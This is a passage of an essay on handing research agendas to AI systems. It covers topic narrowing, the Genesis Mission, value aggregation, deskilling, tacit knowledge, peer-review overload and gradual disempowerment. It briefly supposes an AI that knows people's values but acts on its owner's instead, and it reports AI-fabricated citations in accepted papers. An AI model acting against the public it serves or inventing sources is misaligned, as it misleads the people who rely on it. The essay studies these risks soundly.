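*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when checked against labels from human experts.

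Individual scientists appear to benefit greatly from AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times more papers a year, received 4.84 times more citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, the team turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

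knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the centre. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Scientists therefore built on the same popular results without engaging much with each other's work.

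A contraction of 4.63 percent is modest, and the measure depends on the single most distant paper in each batch. However, a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread over topics, also showed a narrowing. Hao and colleagues also examined why AI spread faster in some areas than in others. A topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. The council's imaginary system likewise favored medicines over ventilation because more data was available on them.

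The study can't show that AI caused the narrowing. Its data mainly cover older kinds of AI: conventional machine learning, such as methods that sort measurements into categories, and deep learning, such as neural networks that recognise images. Results for large language models look similar so far, but Hao and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. In nearly all of these papers, a person must have chosen the question. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers drift toward questions that suit their tools, but it can't show whether an AI system that chose the questions itself would narrow them further.

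AI can also draw research toward neglected subjects. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines the effects of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with a known structure, though early-stage drug development has not followed so far. This is compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues, because if scientists favor subjects with plentiful data, an AI system that supplies data about neglected proteins will lead them to study those proteins.

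### Why variety matters

Suppose ten research groups are trying to stop a dangerous infection, and there are ten approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of working. If every group tries a different approach and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten groups try the same approach, and it works for either all of them or none, the chance of success is only 10 percent.

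| How ten groups divide the work | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent approaches | 65 percent |
| Ten approaches that share an assumption | 45 percent |
| Five independent approaches, two groups on each | 41 percent |
| One approach | 10 percent |

In the second row, all ten approaches rest on one assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 20 percent chance of working, and if it is false, none works. Each approach still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the ten are less varied than they look.

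The calculation leaves out what groups gain from working on the same thing. They can catch one another's mistakes and may be able to share equipment that none could afford alone. "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, examines this kind of trade-off in a case where scientists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. Suppose the better method has a 60 percent chance of success if all ten groups use it, and 55 percent if seven do. The other three groups, using the worse method, have a 25 percent chance. The chance that at least one method succeeds is then 1 − 0.45 × 0.75, or about 66 percent, compared with 60 percent if every group uses the better method.

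But a group that only asks which method is better will always choose the first. Kitcher argued that ambition can solve this problem. If credit goes to whoever succeeds, some groups will prefer a less promising method with few rivals to a crowded one where they would have to share it.

An AI system could narrow research by giving good advice. If ten groups separately ask it which method is more promising, the correct answer is the same for all ten, so they may all choose the same method.

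Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, found a related problem with sharing results too quickly. In his 2007 paper "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities", simulated scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever seems better and shares the results with some of the others. If the new treatment is better but has an unlucky start, and everyone hears about it at once, they may all abandon it, and nobody will collect the data that would have corrected the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to settle on a treatment but were more often right, because some members kept testing the new one.

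Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it. An AI system that reads every result at once and advises every laboratory could make science resemble Zollman's most connected communities. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the treatments differ little and each scientist has little data.

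### A system that is told to diversify

A good reply to these concerns is that the system can be told to diversify. It could estimate how much each extra group would add and send seven groups to one method and three to the other, without relying on anybody's ambition. It could also treat ignorance as a reason to run a test, as many learning algorithms already do. If the council's 40 recommended studies each have a 12 percent chance of success, and it replaces ten of them with ventilation studies at 8 percent, the expected number of successes falls only from 4.8 to 4.4, and the council learns whether ventilation deserves more attention. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of the work by Hao and colleagues, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise", and Heidari and Mohseni accept that more capable systems may be able to compensate for the narrowing.

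I would expect a superintelligent system to be much better at this than today's funding panels.

The reply has limits. Ten proposals from one model may share an assumption that nobody has noticed, as in the second row of the table, and asking the model for more variety won't necessarily remove it. Someone also has to want the variety, but a supplier that advertises its success rate has a reason to avoid the 8 percent studies, and customers who each want the study most likely to succeed may not ask for them. Funders can set rules to protect unpopular approaches, but only if they can tell which approaches really differ. The loss of variety is probably not a permanent feature of AI, but whether anyone corrects it depends a good deal on who owns the system.

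### What the owner wants: the Genesis Mission

The owner of an AI system decides what its training rewards, which data it can use and what it costs to run. If the owner also sells laboratory time, it could rank ideas that need a lot of it slightly higher, and a customer would find this very hard to detect in a ranking of 900 ideas. AI companies already choose some problems for their own reasons, and mathematicians have complained that they pursue famous ones.

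Governments can own such systems too. One example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order put the Energy Secretary in charge and called for a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform" that would draw on the country's supercomputers and scientific data. In a closed loop, the results of each experiment feed directly into the choice of the next. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and the Department of Energy lists its purposes as energy dominance, discovery science and national security.

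Companies have a large part in the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 342 participating institutions, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, while companies lead only 19. But industry partners also supply AI models and software for the platform that all the teams use, which may matter more for the direction of research.

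The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In July 2026 the White House extended it to more than 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October it had 297 projects, and the Department of Energy had begun to call the AI involved "Super Intelligence" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department uses the term for present-day systems that do tasks such as designing enzymes and running particle accelerators, not for superintelligence in the usual sense.

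Officials chose the Genesis Mission's research challenges, scientists proposed projects within them, and the Department of Energy selected projects after a merit review, so AI does not set the mission's agenda. But anyone who wants the money and the platform has to work on something the government has listed. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* set out the first 26 challenges in February 2026. Eight concern nuclear weapons, the security of nuclear materials or nuclear emergencies. At least four others, on nuclear power, microelectronics, data centres and the electricity grid, cite the needs of AI or data centres as a reason for the research. There are good public reasons to study all four, but a striking amount of this AI programme's agenda would help to build more AI.

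*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a review by the think tank IFP, urges the department to offer quantifiable outcomes. That would make the government's choices easier to judge but also favour questions whose answers are easy to measure.

Jeannot, who works at the French computer science institute Inria, expects such a programme to make work on other questions slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids it. There are some early signs of this. UIDP, an American association of universities and companies, reports that a national pool of AI resources for researchers increasingly appears to serve only the Genesis Mission. According to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, the White House has proposed in a report that federal research money in general shift away from universities and toward AI-powered research systems and individual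 scientists.

People disagree about how much the mission has taken from other research. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the administration's goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even if the government spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 2.5 percent of annual federal research spending, which The Next Web puts at roughly $200 billion. The mission can hardly dictate what American scientists study with that amount, but it could have much more influence in fields that depend on its computers.

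### Whether the mission leaves out climate science

Jeannot gives climate science as the main example of a captured agenda, writing that it is missing from the mission's priorities, and "not by accident". The department's list of 26 challenges partly supports this. None of them is about climate change, and the word "climate" doesn't appear in their descriptions. The July list has no climate challenge either. That announcement doesn't name NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and atmosphere, although it includes Earth science among the uses of NASA's data.

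But much research that matters to climate science is included under another name. The challenge "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy" covers the movement of water through land and air and the physics of clouds, which are among the largest sources of uncertainty in climate projections. Its description cites E3SM, a computer model of the Earth that the department developed partly to study long-term climate change.

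The awards put this into practice. DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 58 projects that the department's biological and environmental programme selected in July. Twenty-six fall under the water challenge, and 13 of those study clouds and atmospheric turbulence. One of the 13 will use an automated cloud chamber at Brookhaven National Laboratory to improve how Earth system models represent clouds.

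So Jeannot is right about the stated priorities but goes too far in saying that climate science is absent. The mission lacks a place for questions about the long term. The water challenge covers forecasts over weeks to years. A team could apply to study how clouds will affect reservoirs next season, but would have had no obvious heading for a proposal to predict rainfall in 2080. Jeannot infers the motive from the administration's record on climate policy, which makes it plausible, but the list doesn't include a reason for the omission.

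The work on clouds also shows how scientists adapt when someone else sets the agenda. They describe their questions in the funder's terms and continue as much of their original work as they can. This protects some research, and it would presumably work on an AI system too, at least until the system became good at detecting the practice.

### When foreign funders set the agenda

An owner's priorities can spread to other countries. In June 2026 the United States and Japan began a $1 billion research partnership under the Genesis Mission. Potomac Officers Club lists the partnership's fields as autonomous laboratories, quantum information, materials, fusion, biotechnology and particle physics, all of which were already on the American list. Japan is a scientific power with its own interest in these fields and may well have chosen them anyway, but poorer countries have often had less choice about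 what to research.

Health research in low-income countries is the best-known precedent. In 1990 the international Commission on Health Research for Development reported that about 5 percent of the world's spending on health research went to problems particular to developing countries, which suffered 93 percent of the world's preventable early deaths. The commission urged each country to set its own research priorities. Twenty years later, many countries still depended on foreign money. UNESCO's 2015 science report put the foreign share of all research spending in 2010 at 47 percent in Kenya and 57 percent in Uganda.

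A foreign grant usually pays for a question that interests the funder. A Ugandan hospital might most want to know why its patients miss appointments, but if the available money is for a vaccine trial, its best researchers will work on the trial. They choose this freely and the country's ethics committee approves the study, so there is still formal consent, much as there is on the council's board.

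Large funders can also reduce the variety of opinion. In an internal memo that *The New York Times* reported in 2008, Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research was making independent review difficult. He said too many leading scientists depended on the same money and had reasons to defend one another's work. The foundation also helped pay for the first malaria vaccine the WHO recommended for wide use. Research that someone else has chosen can save many lives, and a country may be better off with it than with none.

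Science as a service might improve on this arrangement, because a country that pays for its own research can ask its own questions. But a supplier that provides access free or at a discount can attach conditions, as funders do. A funder can also provide money without choosing the questions, if it is willing to. From 2001 to 2008, for example, the Netherlands paid for a health research programme in Ghana that was meant to let Ghanaians set the priorities. Maarten Kok and colleagues, who studied the programme in 2017, describe it as an attempt at locally led research driven by local demand.

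### An AI that knew our values perfectly

So far, the trouble has come from AI systems that know too little or owners who want something else. The strongest argument for delegation removes both problems by supposing that the AI understands human values perfectly. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The best research agenda is the one that best serves the values of the people it affects.
2. A superintelligent AI could know those values perfectly, and could predict better than anyone what each line of research would lead to.
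3. It would therefore choose an agenda at least as good as any that people would choose.
4. People should use whichever way of choosing produces the best agenda.

If all four are true, people should let the AI choose.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the second, because an AI could know our values without acting on them, or could act on its owner's instead. Suppose, though, that it serves the public faithfully. There is still a difficulty about whose values it should follow. Imagine that the public consists of three equal groups with these preferences for the council's money:

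| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infections | Dementia | Cancer |
| B | Dementia | Cancer | Infections |
| C | Cancer | Infections | Dementia |

Two of the three groups prefer infections to dementia, two prefer dementia to cancer, and two prefer cancer to infections. Whatever the AI chooses, two thirds of the public would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this puzzle in the eighteenth century, and knowing everyone's preferences perfectly doesn't solve it. The AI could also consider how strongly people feel, but then it needs a rule for weighing one person's strong wish against several people's weak ones, and choosing that rule is a question of values.

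Heidari and Mohseni accept that the AI has perfect knowledge but object to the fourth step. Drawing on Kitcher's later work, they argue that people work out what matters to them partly by discussing it with others, and that values are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered. A defender of delegation can answer that a good enough AI would predict how the discussion would end. Heidari and Mohseni reply with an analogy to elections. Even if an AI could forecast the winner with certainty, people would still have to vote, because the winner's right to govern comes from the debate and the vote. They think the same is true of decisions about what science should study.

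The analogy is persuasive for some decisions. If the council moves a fifth of its money from infections to dementia, the patients who lose out have a reason to accept the decision when they had a say in it, and they can campaign to reverse it. They might be much less satisfied with a correct prediction of what they would have accepted. It is harder to believe that authority matters more than results when the results are very different. If the AI's agenda would save 100,000 more lives a year than the one people would vote for, many of them would probably want the AI's.

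Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. If a research agenda gets its authority from public deliberation, today's agenda has little authority, and an AI that took everyone's preferences into account might be more democratic than a panel of professors.

Evidence from Britain supports this complaint. The James Lind Alliance brings together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with registered trials. Drugs made up 18 percent of the treatments that the groups wanted studied, but 37 percent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 percent of those in commercial ones.

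The same evidence shows that people can deliberate about research without an AI doing it for them. Heidari and Mohseni conclude from the present system's failings that more people should take part in the choice. They welcome AI that gathers preferences and proposes agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging the proposals and can reject them. They also accept that deliberation is expensive and that communities should reserve it for important decisions. The council could ask patients and nurses whether to move money to dementia research, and let the system decide which of two strains of bacteria to test first.

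## How research skill and scientific institutions decline

Patients, nurses and board members can overrule an AI system's research agenda only if someone who knows the field can tell them what is wrong with it. People mostly learn a field by doing the routine work that AI now does well.

### How the loop works

A new doctoral student at the council starts with small jobs, such as cleaning ward records, repeating a published analysis, and growing bacteria that die for no clear reason. The results are worth little, but after a few years she knows which data to distrust. According to Jeannot, a supervisor passes on habits of mind and a feel for when to trust a result, which nobody can fully document.

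If an AI system does the small jobs in an afternoon, it becomes harder to justify hiring the student. Suppose researchers stay at the council for 30 years, so about 33 of the 1,000 leave each year and 33 beginners replace them. If the council starts hiring only ten beginners a year, it still has almost 900 researchers after five years, and with AI's help it publishes more than ever. After 30 years it has 300. Fewer people are left to train beginners or notice the AI's mistakes, so the council gives the AI more of the work and has even less reason to hire beginners.

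An institution could easily drift into this decline because the savings are immediate and most of the harm comes decades later. Expecting automation may be enough to start it. When people think AI will soon do a job, firms spend less on training for it and individuals learn something else, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". A 19-year-old who hears that AI will do all biology by 2035 might sensibly avoid biology, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

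Automation can also make training worse, even if just as many beginners have jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which beginners work beside an expert and end up as skilled as that expert. They exchange their labour for this training because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet. Automation makes their labour less useful to the best experts, who then take on fewer beginners. The rest train with weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach. Output rises at first, but the best methods spread more slowly.

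In the same model, the best experts may instead train more beginners than before if automation saves them enough time to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, since young workers have done worse in occupations where AI can do more of the work. But nobody has yet tracked where those workers went, and Jeannot's version of the loop for science is a forecast without figures. Researchers have tested only the first step of the loop, whether people learn less when AI does the work.

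### Learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of the work of checking an AI system's output. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some members spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

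Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Asked a question or two, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
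| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Let the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, the two people in the group with the highest average score let the AI write their code, which suggests that delegation does less harm if people then work out what the AI did.

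It is also hard to make people work without AI. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway. After stricter warnings in the next pilot, about a quarter still did. The council would probably have the same trouble with its students.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, in about fifty classrooms, took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, and some with only their usual materials. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students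 with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test. Those with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more and did about as well on the test as students who had practised without AI.

The tutor prevented the harm, but the students' huge improvement during practice didn't help them on the test. A supervisor who judged doctoral students by the papers they produced with AI could also mistake good output for learning.

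Price also affects how much people rely on AI, and AI help for scientists keeps getting cheaper. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and that those who asked did worse once it was no longer available.

Learning school mathematics or a coding library is very different from learning to do research. A doctoral student has years to recover from a bad start, and a real project tends to expose people who don't understand what they are doing. But research has no answer key, so a student who has learned little may take longer to realize it.

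### Experts who stop practising

The loop would run faster if experts lost skill as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

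Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. On days with AI, they found one in 25.3 percent. The doctors may therefore have done no better with AI than they had before it arrived, though the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be due to chance.

The study had no comparison group of clinics that never got AI, and the clinics also became busier during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed them to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but there are no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed somewhat, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for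 age and sex.

I doubt these doctors forgot in three months what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, the skill might come back quickly after a period without AI, but the study didn't test this. The closest parallel in research is looking through data for anything odd. Many discoveries began that way, and a scientist who expects the AI to notice oddities may stop looking.

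Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the skills most important for directing research, such as recognising a good question or giving up a bad one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence may be slow to come. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies have usage data on millions of people, but the data record only what people do with the skills they already have. A generation of scientists could therefore learn less without any of the usual statistics showing it.

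### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

If the council lost its experts, it might hope to rebuild their skills later from papers and manuals. Tacit knowledge, which written records don't capture, would make this harder. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines how nuclear weapons spread and what their designers remembered of the work. It concludes that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense become "uninvented". People could build them again but would have to rediscover much of what earlier designers knew.

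Britain's experience is some evidence for this. British scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos and knew that it worked. Yet Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and first tested one in October 1952, more than five years later. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years to invent the bomb, although it had far more money.

The United States later had trouble remaking a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost everyone who knew had retired or left. The problem cost nearly $70 million and delayed the programme by about a year.

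Los Alamos National Laboratory explained in 2009 why Fogbank made by recreating the old process sometimes failed. Modern cleaning methods were removing an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had never known about the impurity, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out.

AI could help with this kind of problem, because an automated laboratory that measured and logged every ingredient might have recorded the impurity before anyone knew it mattered. The council would still need access to those logs, which may belong to its supplier. The Americans recovered Fogbank fairly quickly because they still had many chemists and weapons scientists. A country that had let AI replace its chemists as well would have had nobody to work out what was missing.

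### How many people a skill needs

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how a society can lose skills when too few people learn them. He wanted to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making bone tools in the thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. But their results vary, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the model. The more learners there are, the likelier it is that someone does. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

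change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If α is seven times β, skill holds steady at about 616 learners. It improves in larger groups and declines in smaller ones.

| Number of learners | Change in mean skill per generation, as a multiple of β |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.49 |
| 616 | 0 |
| 300 | −0.72 |
| 100 | −1.82 |

With these numbers, the council's skills improve while it has 1,000 researchers and decline once it has 300, even if the 300 are just as talented and hardworking.

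This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured α and β for infection research, and the result depends heavily on them. If α is six times β, about 227 people are enough, but if it is eight times β, even 1,000 are too few. A good AI tutor could reduce the number of people needed by making copying easier. The council's researchers also learn from scientists elsewhere, so their skills would be in much less danger if the council alone shrank than if the whole field did.

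Critics doubt the model even for Tasmania. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, argued in 2006 that simple tools suited the Tasmanians' environment. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people don't all copy the single best practitioner, and that the archaeological record doesn't show the expected link between population and technology. The model does have some experimental support. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to 16 people learn to make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated skill.

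### Models of knowledge collapse

Knowledge could also decline while the number of researchers stays the same, if each of them makes less effort to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how this might happen. People need general knowledge, such as how bacteria spread, and specific knowledge, such as why one ward has an outbreak. When a microbiologist at the council investigates the outbreak to help the ward, she also learns a little about bacteria that others can use. If an AI system tells her what caused the outbreak, she has less reason to investigate, and others lose the general knowledge she would have gained.

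In slightly simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes like this:

next stock = 1 / (1 / (stock + contributions) + drift)

The stock measures how precisely people know the general facts, contributions are what everyone's effort adds to it, and drift is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge outdated. If the stock is 4 and drift is 0.05, contributions of 1 per period keep the stock at 4. If AI halves contributions to 0.5, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles near 2.9.

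This loss becomes a collapse only if effort keeps falling. In the model, specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, so as general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from investigating a ward and do even less of it. If their effort is sensitive enough to that gain, and the AI's specific advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

Past a certain point, more accurate AI can make society worse off. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the model implies a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI while people rebuild their knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In a hospital, a cap would mean deliberately giving patients worse advice, which would be very hard to defend. A more attractive option is to improve how people share what they learn, which always helps in the model.

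Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the model's results depend on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. Curiosity and professional norms may keep people investigating, or people may turn to harder problems and produce more general knowledge than before. The best-known evidence for the model is that the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may be doing the same thinking in private. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

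The model's most important assumption for research is that AI supplies only specific advice. An AI scientist that discovers how bacteria spread adds to general knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors also consider this case, and find that the stock of general knowledge can still shrink, though not to nothing, as long as AI's contributions can't fully replace people's. A superintelligence might replace them fully. General knowledge would then keep growing while fewer and fewer people understood it, which is a different problem from the one in the model.

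### Why Go players got better

The game of Go provides the best evidence that people can become more skilled after AI surpasses them. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In a 2023 *PNAS* paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' decisions had changed little for decades, but improved markedly after AlphaGo. They also made new kinds of moves more often, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years, so the players seem to have done more than memorise moves that AI programs play.

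However, Go tournaments help protect human skill. Players can't consult a program during a tournament, so anyone who wants to win has to learn to play well, and spectators want to watch people play. A health ministry that wants a treatment has no similar reason to care whether a person found it.

Some competitive programming contests also ban AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that enforces no limit on AI, and checked which of them reached two international contests with such a ban. Two people can produce equally good work with AI even if only one of them has learned anything. The contests' qualifying rounds appear to admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Apart from oral examinations, science has few tests of what people can do without AI, though it could introduce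 more.

A defender of delegation can also say that some skills aren't worth keeping. Scientists used to do long calculations by hand, and few people regret that they stopped. I think this argument is right about many research skills, including some that scientists are proud of. It is much less convincing for the skills people need to tell whether the AI is wrong, and we can't always know in advance which skills those are.

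### More papers than people can check

Scientific institutions depend on the same expertise. In peer review, scientists check one another's papers, usually without pay. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues report in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had received 33,540 abstracts by its January 2026 deadline. If each became a paper with three reviews, ICML would need about 100,000 reviews. At ICLR, a similar conference, one analysis suggests that AI may have written 21 percent of the reviews. More than 50 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025 cited sources that AI had made up.

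Machine learning is an extreme case, and Salatino and colleagues say that they exaggerate the risks on purpose. But other fields have had embarrassments too. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) mentions a peer-reviewed materials science article that began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", a sentence that apparently neither the referees nor the editors had read carefully.

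arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, has tried to limit the flow. From October 1, 2026 it has allowed each submitter only two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. It reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions nevertheless reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

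This doesn't prove that the cap failed, since October has an extra day and submissions might have risen faster without it. But a per-person limit can do little if the growth comes from more people submitting, or if co-authors take turns submitting. The limit also applies equally to a careful scientist with three good papers and someone who generated three in an afternoon, and somebody has to read the papers to tell the two apart.

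AI can do some of the reading that peer review requires. Salatino and colleagues report that an AI reviewer built at Stanford processed more than 20,000 papers in its first week. If such tools catch errors that tired referees miss, science will benefit. But young scientists learn to judge research partly by refereeing it, so handing this work to AI would remove another part of their training. Errors could also survive more easily if similar models wrote and reviewed the paper.

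Chesterman and Loy think universities should concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracking where results come from, and acting as a counterweight to private interests, rather than trying to compete with AI companies at the frontier. This may be the most realistic role for many universities, but they have the expertise to judge research largely because they do so much of it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

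The institutions discussed so far have struggled because they have too few capable people. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that work well without people. They argue that economies and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate their citizens and grant them rights. If AI does the work and generates the state's revenue, those reasons weaken, and people may gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

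They discuss the economy, culture and the state, and mention research only as an area where a similar argument might apply. At the council, a health minister might want to bury a finding about a dangerous hospital. If 200 of the council's researchers threatened to resign in protest, the minister would give way, because the government couldn't easily replace them. If the council bought its research from a supplier instead, the minister would have to worry about only 20 contract managers. Scientists' freedom to publish unwelcome results depends on laws and customs, but also on how much trouble they can cause by leaving.

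*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for commonly assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. People who were losing their jobs and influence might well protest, strike or vote for strict limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and anyone who holds back on AI may lose out to competitors who don't. They could be right, but they are predicting the outcome of a political struggle, and such predictions are often wrong.

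Another reply is that states look after many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and governments are careful not to offend them. The history of oil states suggests that such protections are more likely to survive if they are in place before the government comes to rely less on its people. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and its government has remained answerable to voters even though it relies less on their taxes than most governments do. Many countries that found oil under autocratic rulers are still autocracies. If the same holds for science, the council's researchers should get their right to publish into law while the minister still needs them.

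## Why a buyer of research must still be able to do research

If the council lost most of its researchers, it could still buy research, but it could judge that research only with what its own people know. If the supplier's AI system sometimes makes mistakes, or its owner wants something the council doesn't, the council has to work out which results to trust and which advice to refuse. It might not need that knowledge if the system were always right and always served the council's aims.

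### What a firm learns by doing research

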